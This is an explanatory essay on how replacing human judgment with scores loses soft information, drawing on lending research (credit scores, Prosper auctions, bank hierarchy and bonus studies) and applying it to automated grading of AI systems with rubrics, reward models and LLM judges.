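# What Is Lost When Scores Replace Human Judgment: Evidence from Lending and Lessons for Overseeing AI

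## Hard information, soft information and how AI systems are graded

A bank can judge a loan application in two ways. In the older way, a loan officer who has dealt with the borrower for years spends several hours considering the purpose of the loan in light of what they know about local business, then says yes or no. In the newer way, a computer multiplies each of a few figures, such as income, debts and past payments, by a weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total clears a cut-off. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in *Information*, a survey of economic research on the subject, point out that both methods produce a yes or no, but the second uses much less information.

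In the 1950s, American mortgage and consumer lending was mostly local and personal. It is now national and based largely on scores. AI developers have begun a similar change, increasingly using programs and AI models to grade work that people used to read and judge. Economists have studied for decades what banks gained and lost from the switch, and their terms apply fairly well to AI.

### What makes information hard

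Economists call the figures that go into a credit score hard information, and they call much of what the loan officer knows soft information. Liberti and Petersen identify three features of hard information. First, people record it as numbers, such as sales, stock returns and payments made on time. Second, those numbers mean the same thing to anyone who receives them, regardless of who collected them or in what circumstances. Third, the person who collects them need not be the person who decides. A borrower can type an income into a mortgage app with no bank employee present, and a computer elsewhere can decide on the loan. People tend to communicate soft information, such as opinions, rumours and a manager's plans for next year, in speech or text, and the person who gathers it is often the one who has to act on it.

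Delegating the job of collecting information also requires knowing in advance what to ask for and how to weigh the answer. Loan officers often don't know this. A borrower's remark in March may matter only in November, when the business runs short of cash, and it is difficult to classify information by its use before anyone has thought of that use.

Information can be soft even when it is recorded as a number. Suppose a bank tells its officers to rate each borrower's honesty from 1 to 5. One officer gives a 3 to anyone who has never lied to her. Another gives a 3 only to people he would trust with his house keys. The ratings fit into a database, but nobody at head office can tell what a 3 means without knowing who gave it.

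Liberti and Petersen reproduce a form on which loan officers at an international bank grade business clients from 1 (best) to 7. A market share above 20 per cent gets a 3 and a share above 10 per cent gets a 4, which anyone with the sales figures could check. Officers also grade each client's "Ability to Act Decisively", from "Proven to be Very Strong" down to "Hopeless". Grades 4 and 5 for this trait have identical wording, "Good, but Untested", so only the officer knows what separates them. Hard and soft information are therefore two ends of a continuum, and a single form can include entries from most of that range.

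Contract theorists draw a related distinction between observable and verifiable information. Information is observable if the people dealing with each other can see it, and verifiable if an outsider, such as a court, could look at the same evidence and read it the same way. A loan officer can produce records showing that a borrower paid every bill on time. The officer may be just as sure that the borrower is honest, and may be right, but have no evidence to show a judge. *The wrong kind of information* (2023) models decision makers who fear lawsuits, such as a policy maker who relies partly on experts' reports, which a court can examine, and partly on private expertise, which it cannot. In the model, improving the unverifiable information always raises overall efficiency, while improving the verifiable information can lower it. This result is theoretical and concerns people who fear being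 sued, but it counts against the assumption that more checkable evidence must lead to better decisions.

Hardening means turning soft information into a number or category, usually with some loss. Credit agencies were doing this in the nineteenth century, when railways and the telegraph opened distant markets to American merchants, who needed to know which strangers would pay. The agencies collected facts and gossip from local merchants, lawyers and bankers and reduced them to two ratings, one for net worth and one for general ability and willingness to repay. They kept fuller reports at their offices for subscribers who paid extra. Liberti and Petersen cite work by the sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen, who found that those reports predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. Some of that gap may have been deliberate, since the agencies could charge extra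 for information they left out of the ratings.

Any decision turns some soft information into hard information, because a yes or no holds less than the conversation behind it. Liberti and Petersen see little harm in this when the decision is the final step. The loss matters when other people base later decisions on the result and can no longer consult the conversation.

Modern mortgage lending relies heavily on two such numbers. The FICO score ranks US borrowers by their chance of a negative credit event, such as a seriously late payment, within two years. The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the size of the mortgage as a percentage of the home's value, so a $180,000 loan on a $200,000 house has an LTV of 90 per cent. The LTV is softer than it looks, because somebody has to estimate what the house is worth. Numbers like these helped make large-scale securitization possible. In securitization,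 lenders pool loans and sell them to investors, who then bear the risk of default. The investors never meet the borrowers, so they can price the loans only on what the lender can pass along, which is the hard information.

### How people and programs grade AI systems

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text and computer code and, when it works as an agent, takes actions such as booking a flight. The most direct way to judge this output is to ask people. Raters compare two answers and pick the better one, or score a single answer on a scale. Developers bring in specialists for medicine or law. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls human grading the "gold standard" for quality, but also slow and expensive. Developers therefore look for an automated grader, a program or AI model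 that does the scoring instead.

The simplest automated grader is ordinary code. A unit test runs software and checks that it does what it should. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), gives an AI system real problem reports from popular Python projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed fix. The fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution. Such checks produce about the hardest information available on AI, since anyone who reruns them should get the same result.

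It can also be consistently wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a test of whether AI can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader was rejecting 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991…. The researcher also found vague instructions and some tasks that nobody could have reproduced exactly. The score rose to 95 per cent after these faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive software set-up.

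Much of what people want from a chatbot has no answer key. One solution is a reward model. Developers collect many human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model to predict those choices. The reward model can then give any new answer a single number, called the reward signal, and training pushes the language model towards answers that raise it. Human judgment still plays a part, but indirectly, because raters' earlier choices about other answers replace a person reading this one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, object that a single number offers little insight into why an answer succeeded or failed.

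Rubrics are meant to fix that. A rubric is a written list of criteria and points. Some rubrics score several qualities on a scale, and others, which Chen and colleagues call atomic, reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, writes the reward for a yes-or-no rubric as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Take an imaginary rubric for a question about chest pain, with 5 points for telling the person to seek emergency care, 3 for explaining why and 1 for being brief. An answer that gives the right instruction briefly, with no explanation, scores (5 + 1) / 9, or about 0.67.

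A rubric score is calculated like a credit score, as a weighted sum of a few variables, but the inputs are different. Payment records are already hard information when the bank adds them up. With a rubric, a person or a model must first decide whether the answer "explains why", and judgments like this turn soft information into hard information within each criterion.

A large language model (LLM) usually does the grading. Developers give it the question, the answer and the criterion and ask for a verdict, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. A judge can also work without a rubric, by choosing the better of two answers. The method is cheap and handles open-ended work, but it has well-known weaknesses. *CDRRM* (2026), which proposes a new way to generate rubrics, notes that verdicts can depend on the order and length of the answers and can change when the same judge grades the same thing again.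 *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) adds that judges often just read the response, so they may fail to verify even mechanical requirements such as a word limit, and it proposes giving them tools.

An example in Anthropic's guide shows how closely AI grading resembles the bank's form. An agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. One grader checks whether the refund went through, and another uses a language model to judge whether the "Agent showed empathy for customer's frustration". Both results can be entered in the same spreadsheet as a pass or a fail, but the second has the same problem as the honesty rating. Using one judge model for every case avoids the kind of variation found among a hundred loan officers, but it doesn't bring the model's reading of "empathy" any closer to the customer's.

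### How far automated grading has replaced people

Developers now use automated graders at every stage of an AI system's life. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes training rewards that come from human feedback, from checkable answers in mathematics and code, and from rubrics that a language model applies. It warns that the rubric approach depends strongly on the quality of the grader. Anthropic recommends running automated tests before release, on every change to an agent and every new model, as the first line of defence. After release, teams monitor errors and usage in the live product, compare versions on real users and collect complaints. People still read a sample of transcripts each week. Anthropic would reserve large, structured human studies for calibrating the judge models and for output so subjective that human consensus is the only standard available.

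Benchmarks had comparatively little human judgment for scores to replace. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks from 2018 to 2024 and found that 81.3 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching against an answer key, 17.1 per cent used LLM judges and 13.0 per cent used human ratings. Only 1.8 per cent used human ratings alone.

The change is much more visible in research on open-ended text, where human marking used to be common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1 per cent before 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the share using human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 per cent. Only 16 per cent of the 2025 papers reported checking an LLM judge against human evaluators. Of the 433 papers that used both methods, 179 made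 no explicit comparison, although about three quarters of those had scored at least one quality both ways and so already had the data for an easy check.

Machines are not simply replacing people. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that human evaluation is growing, but more slowly than the research itself. At ACL, a leading conference on language technology, 192 of 289 papers on generating long-form text included human evaluation in 2023 (66 per cent), compared with 351 of 806 in 2025 (44 per cent). Both teams used language models to do most of the reading and checked samples by hand. Mei and colleagues also see people taking on the new job of checking the LLM judges, although the figures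 vary too much from year to year to show a steady trend.

Unlike the academic papers above, the evidence from companies consists of advice and anecdote, but it points the same way. Anthropic tells developers to use code-based graders where possible, language models where necessary and people "judiciously", and says that occasional human review is enough once the system is robust. In its developer documentation, Anthropic prefers many questions with slightly weaker automated grading to a few that people grade well by hand. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to LLM graders, with criteria set by its product team and periodic checks by people. But Anthropic also says it does not take a test score at face value until someone has examined the test in detail and read some of the transcripts.

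People can be least involved in grading when it is used for training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model write the rubric from the question and a reference answer, sorting the criteria into essential, important, optional and pitfalls. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains its grader on marks from several leading AI models, taking the median mark for each criterion. If the two methods were combined, one model would write the criteria and a second, trained on other models' marks, would apply them. A person may have supplied the reference answer, but nobody would have to read the response being scored.

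Banks went through a similar change decades earlier, and their experience raises three questions about AI. The first is what the score omits. A good reviewer may notice things that predict the outcome but have no place on the form. For example, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about a GPT-4o update that had done well on the company's automated tests. OpenAI released the update and then withdrew it in April 2025. The second question is what information people stop gathering. A loan officer whose impressions cannot affect the decision has little reason to form any, and a reviewer of AI output may be in the same position. The third is what happens when people adapt their behaviour to the score. In the US market for subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit, default models fitted to earlier loans became unreliable as securitization grew.

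## What lenders know beyond the credit score

Loan officers seldom write down everything behind a decision, which makes their soft information hard to study. But they usually record a rating, an approval or an interest rate, which a researcher can compare with the borrower's credit score. When two borrowers have the same score and the officer rates one higher, the officer may know something about that borrower or may just like that borrower better. One way to find out is to see who defaults over the next few years.

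### The residual test

The residual test makes this comparison for many loans at once. It checks whether the part of a human rating that the score does not explain still predicts the outcome. Call the officer's rating $H$ and the credit score $S$. The first step is a regression, which finds the straight line that best predicts the rating from the score:

$$H = a + bS + u$$

The residual, $u$, is the gap between the rating the officer gave and the rating one would expect from the score alone. The second step uses both the score and the residual to predict default, $D$, which is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 otherwise:

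$$D = c + dS + eu + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the part of default that neither of them predicts. If $e$ is close to zero, the officers' departures from the score did not help predict default. If higher ratings mean safer borrowers and $e$ is clearly negative, the officers knew something that the score lacked.

Here is an invented example with 400 loans, 100 in each row. Officers rate borrowers from 1 to 10, and 10 is safest.

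| Credit score | Officer's rating | Rating expected from the score | Residual | Defaults per 100 loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 30 |
| 600 | 5 | 4 | +1 | 20 |
| 700 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 15 |
| 700 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 5 |

The score predicts defaults, since the default rate is 25 per cent at 600 and 10 per cent at 700. But at either score, borrowers whom the officers rated higher than expected defaulted less. Each extra rating point is associated with 5 fewer defaults per 100 loans, so $e$ is −0.05. If the officers had assigned the extra points at random, both rows at 600 would show about 25 defaults and both rows at 700 about 10.

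Even a clear result does not show what kind of information the officers had. A job change that an officer saw on a borrower's recent payslip is hard information, but it will be included in $u$ if the score does not cover it. Researchers who want to isolate soft information therefore put every recorded fact they have into the first regression, along with the score. The residual also includes any prejudice the officer had, which may weaken the link between the residual and default.

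The test also covers only approved loans, because refused applications have no repayment outcome. It therefore leaves out refusals, which may include an officer's best judgments.

The test's result can also depend on whether $H$ is the loan officers' opinions or their decisions. Liberti and Petersen describe a 2013 study by Hans Degryse and colleagues in which soft information helped predict default even after accounting for public information such as financial statements, but the loan officers' discretionary actions did not predict default.

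### Being near the borrower

If loan officers learn about borrowers by meeting them, they should know more about those who are nearby. Sumit Agarwal and Robert Hauswald tested this in *Distance and Private Information in Lending* (2010), which looks at how branch officers adjusted a bank's internal score in a market with little public information about borrowers. According to Liberti and Petersen's summary, proximity made soft information easier to collect, and the bank's internal credit assessments reflected it.

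Distance is only a proxy for what a loan officer knows, though, and nearby borrowers may differ from distant ones in other ways. Liberti and Petersen concede that the usual reading of such studies, that soft information is hard to pass along over long distances, rests largely on a correlation between distance and the features of loans. They give more weight to a 2016 study by Agarwal and Hauswald, which found that the bank gave its loan officers more authority over lending decisions because information was hard to pass along. This suggests that the officers had something to add.

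There is similar evidence from outside banking. Xavier Giroud (2013) studied what happened when new airline routes shortened the trip between companies' headquarters and their distant factories. Neither the headquarters nor the factories had moved, so it is easier to treat the change in travel time as the cause. It affected both investment and productivity at the factories, which makes sense if managers learn things on a visit that they cannot get from a spreadsheet.

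Alexander Butler (2008) studied bonds issued by American state and local governments. Investment banks with a local office handled about 80 per cent of them and sold them at higher prices than banks without one. The advantage was largest for bonds with a low credit rating or none, where hard information for investors was scarcest.

### Sixty strangers and a credit score

The most detailed evidence comes from lenders who never met the borrower. Prosper, an American website founded in 2006, lets individuals lend to one another. In its early years it used auctions. A borrower asked for up to $25,000 over three years, named the highest interest rate they would accept, and posted a description of themselves and often a picture. Lenders could bid as little as $50. If the bids came to more than the borrower wanted, the lenders willing to accept the lowest rates won. Half of the funded loans had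 at least 60 lenders.

Prosper also ran a credit check and showed lenders the borrower's debts, late payments and similar facts. Lenders did not see the exact credit score, only which of seven categories it fell into, and most categories were 40 points wide. Iyer, Khwaja and colleagues (2016), in *Screening Peers Softly*, obtained the exact scores from Prosper. They could then treat the interest rate as the lenders' collective rating, with a higher rate meaning a riskier borrower, and compare it with the exact score. Their data cover 194,033 listings from February 2007 to October 2008. Lenders funded 17,212 of these, and 30.6 per cent of the funded loans defaulted.

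The comparison uses the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect measure gets 1. Credit-scoring companies consider an improvement of 0.01 worth having.

| What predicts default | AUC |
|---|---|
| Exact credit score | 0.625 |
| Interest rate set by lenders | 0.682 |
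| Statistical model using all standard financial data | 0.710 |
| The same model with other coded facts from the listing | 0.714 |

Out of every 100 pairs of borrowers, the lenders ranked about 68 correctly and the credit score about 63. Iyer and colleagues put the lenders' advantage at 45 per cent, which is correct if one counts only the improvement over a coin toss (0.182 against 0.125). Experian, the credit bureau, had designed the score to work well on small, risky borrowers.

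High interest rates could themselves cause defaults, which would make the lenders' predictions self-fulfilling. Iyer and colleagues checked this at the borders between credit score categories. A borrower with a score of 639 is practically identical to one with 640, but falls into a worse category and so pays a higher rate. If higher rates caused defaults, defaults should jump at the border as rates do. The researchers found no sign of such a jump. Their estimate is imprecise, but it rules out an effect large enough to explain the lenders' success.

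The third row of the table shows that the lenders outperformed the credit score but did worse than a regression. The regression did not use the pictures or the borrowers' stories. It used the credit score, the borrower's debts and late payments, and recent facts about employment, all weighted specifically for Prosper's borrowers. A good deal of what the lenders knew beyond the credit score could therefore have been hard information that the score left out or weighted badly.

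The model had an advantage that nobody has when making a loan. Iyer and colleagues fitted it to a random half of the loans and tested it on the other half, so it had already learned how other loans from the same months turned out. In this comparison, the lenders achieved 87 per cent of the model's predictive power, again measured as improvement over a coin toss. When they fitted the model to the earlier loans and tested it on the later ones, the lenders achieved 93 per cent.

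Iyer and colleagues used a residual test to estimate how much soft information helped lenders predict default. They first predicted the interest rate from everything they could code, including the standard financial data, the borrower's maximum rate, the purpose of the loan, the length of the sentences and the share of misspelled words. The residual was the part of the lenders' judgment that came from reading the text, looking at the pictures, or anything else the coding had missed. On its own, it predicted default with an AUC of about 0.54 and accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation in defaults.

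The effect is real but small, and the estimate may be slightly too high because the residual can pick up hard information that the first regression modeled poorly. It is also unclear how the result applies to a bank. Sixty people bidding with their own money can cancel out one another's mistakes, while a single loan officer has no one to offset theirs. But a loan officer can visit the borrower's shop, and the Prosper lenders had only a web page.

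Like the local bond dealers, the Prosper lenders got relatively more out of soft information where hard information was weak. Iyer and colleagues measured what the standard financial data added for someone who already had the rest of the listing. The AUC was 0.592 for borrowers in the top three credit categories and 0.573 for those in the bottom four. The text and pictures contributed about the same amount in both groups. A lender who drops soft information to save money therefore loses relatively more of what it knows about its riskier applicants.

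### What the credit bureaus kept in the office

The American credit bureaus of the nineteenth century sold the same information in both soft and hard form. Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist, founded the first important one, the Mercantile Agency (later R. G. Dun), in 1841, after his own business failed in the panic of 1837. According to Bunk's *Rate the Room*, an excerpt from a history of credit rating, Tappan recruited confidential correspondents around the country, who mailed reports on local firms to an office in New York. Clerks there copied and edited the reports for subscribers. By August 1841 the agency had 133 subscribers, mostly in the dry-goods trade.

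Tappan invited sceptical merchants to test the agency for free. They could bring a list of the bad debts they had made since it opened and look up what its books had recorded about each debtor at the time of the sale. This was a clever advertisement, and similar to what Iyer and colleagues did with Prosper's loans. But a list of bad debts could show only how many failures the agency had predicted, not how many sound firms it had also marked as risky, so an agency that marked every firm as risky would have passed.

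The sociologist Barry Cohen, quoted by Liberti and Petersen, called the reports a "variable and unsystematic combination of facts and rumors" about a firm and its owner's personality and family. Carruthers and Cohen found that these reports outperformed the published ratings. This finding is valuable because the same agency produced both, using the same correspondents, so better sources cannot explain the difference.

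Hardening may not be the whole explanation, even apart from the agencies' commercial motive for holding material back. The agencies published the ratings in quarterly books, so some may have been out of date by the time a merchant checked them against the file.

Other evidence suggests that the published ratings were poor, but there is little of it. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Historical Study of Trust and Credit in the United States*, a summary of a research grant, describes earlier work in which Carruthers found that Dun's ratings of Chicago firms around 1879 were poor predictors of default. Chicago was booming as it rebuilt after the fire of 1871, and few firms in the sample defaulted, which makes it hard to show that any rating predicted default. The grant was to add more Chicago firms and others from Boston, Peoria and Springfield. Flandreau (2014) quotes a letter to the *New York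 Times* from 1900 about two firms that had just failed. Both had been given the top credit rating and an estimated capital of $750,000 to $1 million, but according to the writer neither had a dollar. We can't judge how often the ratings were right from two failures chosen by an angry correspondent.

*Clarke has obtained Reports*, a paper on Dun's ledgers, notes that critics at the time also complained that the reports were open to honest mistakes and malicious rumour. Some of the soft information in them was probably rubbish, but the reports were still useful.

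### Coarse categories and missing boxes

Hardening loses information in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is when a form covers the right subject in too little detail. Prosper's categories did this to the credit score itself, showing borrowers with scores of 601 and 638 both as a D. Interest rates dropped by about 2.2 percentage points on average at each border into a better category, so missing a border by a few points could make a loan more expensive.

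Iyer and colleagues estimate that lenders used other facts in the listing to infer about a third of the difference in creditworthiness that the exact score would have shown them within a category. They offered borrowers at the top of a category interest rates about 1.4 percentage points lower than borrowers at the bottom, although all of them had the same label. The lenders would not have needed to infer this if Prosper had shown them the exact score, which it had. Designers of forms can usually prevent this kind of loss by using a finer scale.

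Information is also lost when a rating system has no category for it because nobody foresaw that it would matter. A finer scale doesn't help with this. Even if a bureau had rated wealth in a hundred steps, the rating would have had no place for what a correspondent had heard about the owner's family.

Prosper's auction needed a starting point, so borrowers had to name the highest interest rate they would accept, which banks do not usually ask for. Of the 40 variables that Iyer and colleagues examined, this rate was the second most useful to lenders trying to work out the hidden credit score. The researchers suggest that creditworthy borrowers can Name a low maximum and risk getting no loan because other lenders are available to them, while desperate borrowers can't take that risk.

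Once somebody has noticed such a fact, lenders can add it to the form, and Iyer and colleagues recommend that banks consider adding the maximum rate. The gain would be small, since adding it to the model that used all the standard data raised the AUC only from 0.7103 to 0.7135. The harder problem is discovering the next such fact, which a loan officer might learn in conversation but would not find on a form.

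### Can software read the rest?

A language model can now read a loan officer's notes in seconds, which raises the objection that all this is out of date. Liberti and Petersen considered that objection in 2018, when software had already become much better at handling text. They replied that one can always produce a number from a text, and the question is how much valuable information is lost in the process. How much a language model loses when it turns those notes into a score therefore has to be measured.

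The theoretical paper *Information Span in Credit Market Competition* (He, Huang and Parlatore, 2024) distinguishes two ways such software can improve a lender's information, which people often confuse. Greater precision means measuring the same characteristics of a borrower more accurately. A wider span means that hard data cover characteristics that only a person could judge before. In the paper's example of farm lending, a specialist once had to visit the farm to see how the farmer rotated crops and controlled pests, and to check the state of the barns. Satellite images and AI can now supply some of this information remotely, though the visit is still useful.

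In one model, two banks compete for a borrower. Each has a computer system that rates the borrower good or bad, and each makes an offer only if its own system's rating is good. One bank is a specialist that has also met the borrower, and it uses what it learned to set the interest rate. The other bank therefore risks the winner's curse, because it tends to win a borrower when the specialist, which knows more, has asked for a high rate.

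Widening the span of the data helps the outsider, because its computer picks up part of what the specialist learned in person. Greater precision often hurts the outsider. When both lenders' computers become more accurate, they agree more often, so the outsider more often bids against the specialist while still knowing nothing about the soft characteristics. In the model, a wider span always increases the total value of funded projects.

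The result is theoretical, and He and colleagues focus more on competition between banks than on lost information. But the distinction between precision and span is useful to anyone buying software. A program that reads payslips with fewer errors improves precision but doesn't add any of the missing kinds of information. A program that finds signs of trouble in the family business in an officer's notes may widen the span, if it reads them correctly. He and colleagues don't test whether real software does this, but they cite studies in which unusual data helped lenders, including one that used transactions and customer ratings from the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba to improve credit assessments.

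Early attempts in finance to turn news into numbers had limited success. Liberti and Petersen describe how researchers tried to explain share price movements by coding company announcements, at first only by whether a dividend had gone up, gone down or stayed the same. The coding became more elaborate, but even on days with big announcements, the models Richard Roll tested in the 1980s explained only a small part of why some shares moved more than others. Some of the rest was probably noise from the trading process, and some was rumour and interpretation, which traders took into account and the models could not. Modern language models process text far better than anything available then, so these results are weak evidence about what today's models can do.

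Iyer and colleagues' coding of the Prosper listings was crude by today's standards too. Counts of misspelled words and dollar signs capture little of why somebody wants a loan. A language model might well extract much of what the lenders learned from the text, and perhaps from the pictures. Prosper would be a favourable place to try, since the lenders never met the borrowers and nearly everything they knew about them was on the screen.

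A bank could settle this with the residual test. It would have the model rate each file from its contents, add that rating to the first regression alongside the credit score, and check whether the loan officers' residual still predicted default. If not, the model would have captured whatever the officers knew that mattered for default. If so, the bank would have an estimate of what it would lose by relying on the model alone.

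Language models have one clear advantage with facts whose importance nobody foresaw. Using soft information once depended on the loan officer remembering a conversation when it became relevant. A language model can reread ten years of notes whenever somebody thinks of a new question, even after the officer has left. This works only if the officer wrote such details down and the bank kept the full notes, not just a score derived from them. An officer who expects a computer to make the decision may not bother to record those details.

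## Why people stop gathering information the score does not use

Visiting a borrower's workshop takes a loan officer an afternoon. The trip may be worth the time if it can change the bank's decision, but the officer has little reason to go if a computer will decide from figures already on file. This kind of loss is worse than hardening, because somebody may still remember what a form left out, but no finer scale or better software can recover what an officer would have noticed on a visit that never happened.

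### Little Rock and Tulsa

Stein's *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (2000; final version 2002) models this intuition. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock, Arkansas, who works hard to learn which local businesses deserve a loan. Then a superior decides that prospects look better in Tulsa and moves the money there. The officer can no longer lend and can't prove to anyone else that the local businesses are sound, so the work is wasted. An officer who expects this puts less effort into learning about local businesses.

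In the model, a firm has two divisions, each with a manager and two possible projects. Each project has an even chance of being good or bad. The firm has four units of money and can put up to two into each project. In Stein's illustrative numbers, one unit earns a net 0.10 in a good project and 0.05 in a bad one, while two units in a good project earn 0.19. A manager with two units, one good project and one bad one should put both units into the good project, because that earns 0.19 and splitting them earns 0.15. Managers who work harder are more likely to find out whether their projects are good or bad.

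Suppose that each manager runs an independent firm and always has two units to invest. Knowing the projects' quality helps only if one is good and the other bad, which happens half the time. The expected gain from being informed is

$$\Delta_{\text{independent}} = \frac{g_2 - g_1 - b_1}{2} = \frac{0.19 - 0.10 - 0.05}{2} = 0.02$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the returns on one and two units in a good project, and $b_1$ is the return on one unit in a bad project.

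Now put a chief executive above both managers. With probability $q$, she learns whether either division has two good projects. If only one does, she gives it all four units. A manager with one good project and one bad one then loses the whole budget whenever she learns that the other division has two good ones, and there is a one-in-four chance that it does. Stein's formula for the gain from being informed simplifies to

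$$\Delta_{\text{hierarchy}} = \left(1 - \frac{q}{4}\right)\Delta_{\text{independent}}$$

Even if the chief executive always learns the truth ($q = 1$), the gain falls only from 0.02 to 0.015. How much less the manager works depends on how strongly effort responds to reward, and Stein needs an extreme case to show managers giving up altogether. So the model is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. But Stein's managers can still use what they know most of the time, whereas a loan officer at a bank where a score settles every application never could, and the gain would fall to zero.

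Managers who can prove what they find, however, work harder when they have a boss. A manager with evidence of two good projects can use it to win a bigger budget, and can keep quiet about evidence of two bad ones. With the same numbers, if the evidence is always verifiable, this raises the gain from being informed by at least 0.25, which is more than ten times what an independent manager gets.

The extra work may not help the firm much. In one version of the model, managers choose between looking for soft information and looking for hard information, which is more difficult to find. With Stein's numbers, they would still look for hard information even if the same effort were only a tenth as likely to uncover it as to uncover soft information, because only hard information brings in money. The firm can end up with reports that are "very well-documented, but ultimately not terribly informative".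 Stein gives the example of an academic department head who asks for outside letters after deciding to offer somebody tenure. The head may learn nothing new from the letters, but they help to persuade the dean.

Stein's evidence comes mostly from bank mergers. When large banks took over small ones, they tended to cut lending to small businesses, which depends heavily on soft information. The merged banks do not seem to have been cutting only bad loans. Berger and colleagues (1998) found that other banks in the same area lent to many of the dropped borrowers, and Sapienza (1998) found that a borrower's credit quality did not affect whether the merged bank dropped it. Stein concedes that this evidence doesn't show why large banks are worse at this kind of lending.

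### What reaches the top of a bank

José Liberti and Atif Mian (2009) found that banks relied more on hard information when more layers of hierarchy separated the loan officer from the credit committee, according to a brief summary in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014).

Liberti (2005), in *How Does Organizational Form Matter?*, followed corporate loan applications through a foreign bank in Argentina in 1998. When a loan needed approval from higher up, hard information explained relatively more of how much credit the bank granted, and soft information relatively less. Large and complicated loans tend to go higher, but the pattern held after Liberti controlled for each application's complexity. Personal contact also mattered, since among loans at the same level of approval, soft information counted for more if the approver worked in the same branch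 as the loan officer.

Soft information did reach the higher levels, but mainly when the bank had reason to doubt the numbers, for instance because the accounts were out of date or no top-quality auditor had endorsed them. This is evidence against Stein's assumption that nobody can pass soft information upwards, and it suggests that senior bankers can use it.

An officer may know a great deal about a borrower that head office ignores, so the weight a bank gives to soft information doesn't show how much its officers gather. Earlier work by Liberti on the same bank comes closer to testing effort, because between 1999 and 2001 the bank gave some of its account officers more authority over loans. Liberti found that this benefited the bank and increased the transmission and use of soft information. This is consistent with people working harder on information they can act on, although the result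 comes from a single bank.

### Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure

A loan officer can keep the power to decide and still stop gathering information if the bank rewards something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why with the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test results. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder, but critics expected teachers to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

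In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the answer depends on how the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy. Suppose the school can measure basic skills perfectly and creative thinking not at all. The best rate of bonus for basic skills is then

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and $B_2$ is the value of a little more effort on creative thinking. $C_{12}$ measures how much more burdensome extra work on one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly teaching creative thinking becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it.

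Suppose a little more drilling in the basics and a little more teaching of creative thinking are each worth 10 to the school. If an hour of drilling leaves the teacher tired and short of time, $C_{12}$ is positive. With $C_{12}/C_{22}$ at 0.6, the best bonus is only 4, because a larger one would pull too much effort away from creative thinking. But pupils who know the basics may be easier to teach everything else. In that case $C_{12}$ is negative, and with a ratio of −0.6 the best bonus is 16.

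Employers sometimes do best by paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder and can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but has trouble measuring courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, and the builder can shift effort freely between those and punctuality, the owner should pay a fixed amount with no reward for finishing on time. The proof assumes people will do some work without a bonus because they enjoy it up to a point, or at least don't mind it. That may well be true of loan officers on a fixed salary.

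### A bank that paid for volume

For many years, loan officers at one of the largest American commercial banks earned a fixed salary for screening small-business loans. In January 2005 the bank's New England division cut the salaries of about half of them to 80 per cent of the old level and added a bonus. Half of the performance formula depended on the dollars they lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they reached decisions. The bank also wanted these officers to seek out new customers. As a safeguard, officers were ineligible for the scheme if unsatisfactory underwriting exceeded 5 per cent of their approvals.

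Agarwal and Ben-David compared the two groups using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005. Officers' records were split between two personnel databases left over from past mergers, and the bank chose the bonus group by database. The assignment was not random, but the groups' applications and loans had looked similar in 2004.

The bank changed how it paid people but did not automate anything. It kept all the loans, so the officers could not pass bad ones to outside investors. The officers still interviewed applicants and gave each one a risk rating, and local committees that included them still made the lending decisions.

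The officers on bonuses made 31 per cent more loans than one would expect from the comparison group, and their loans were 15 per cent larger. According to the paper's abstract, the officers attracted new applications, but Agarwal and Ben-David found no significant increase in their own tests. The officers approved applications more often. They also gave 17.4 per cent of successful applicants a larger loan than requested, compared with about 3.5 per cent in the comparison group.

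The borrowers' credit scores, the officers' ratings of them and the interest rates they paid were all statistically indistinguishable from those in the comparison group. Yet 5.2 per cent of their loans were at least 90 days late within a year, against 4.2 per cent in the comparison group, a rate 24 per cent higher. The weight of outside credit scores in approval decisions nearly doubled, while the weight of the officers' own ratings fell by two-thirds, to a negligible level.

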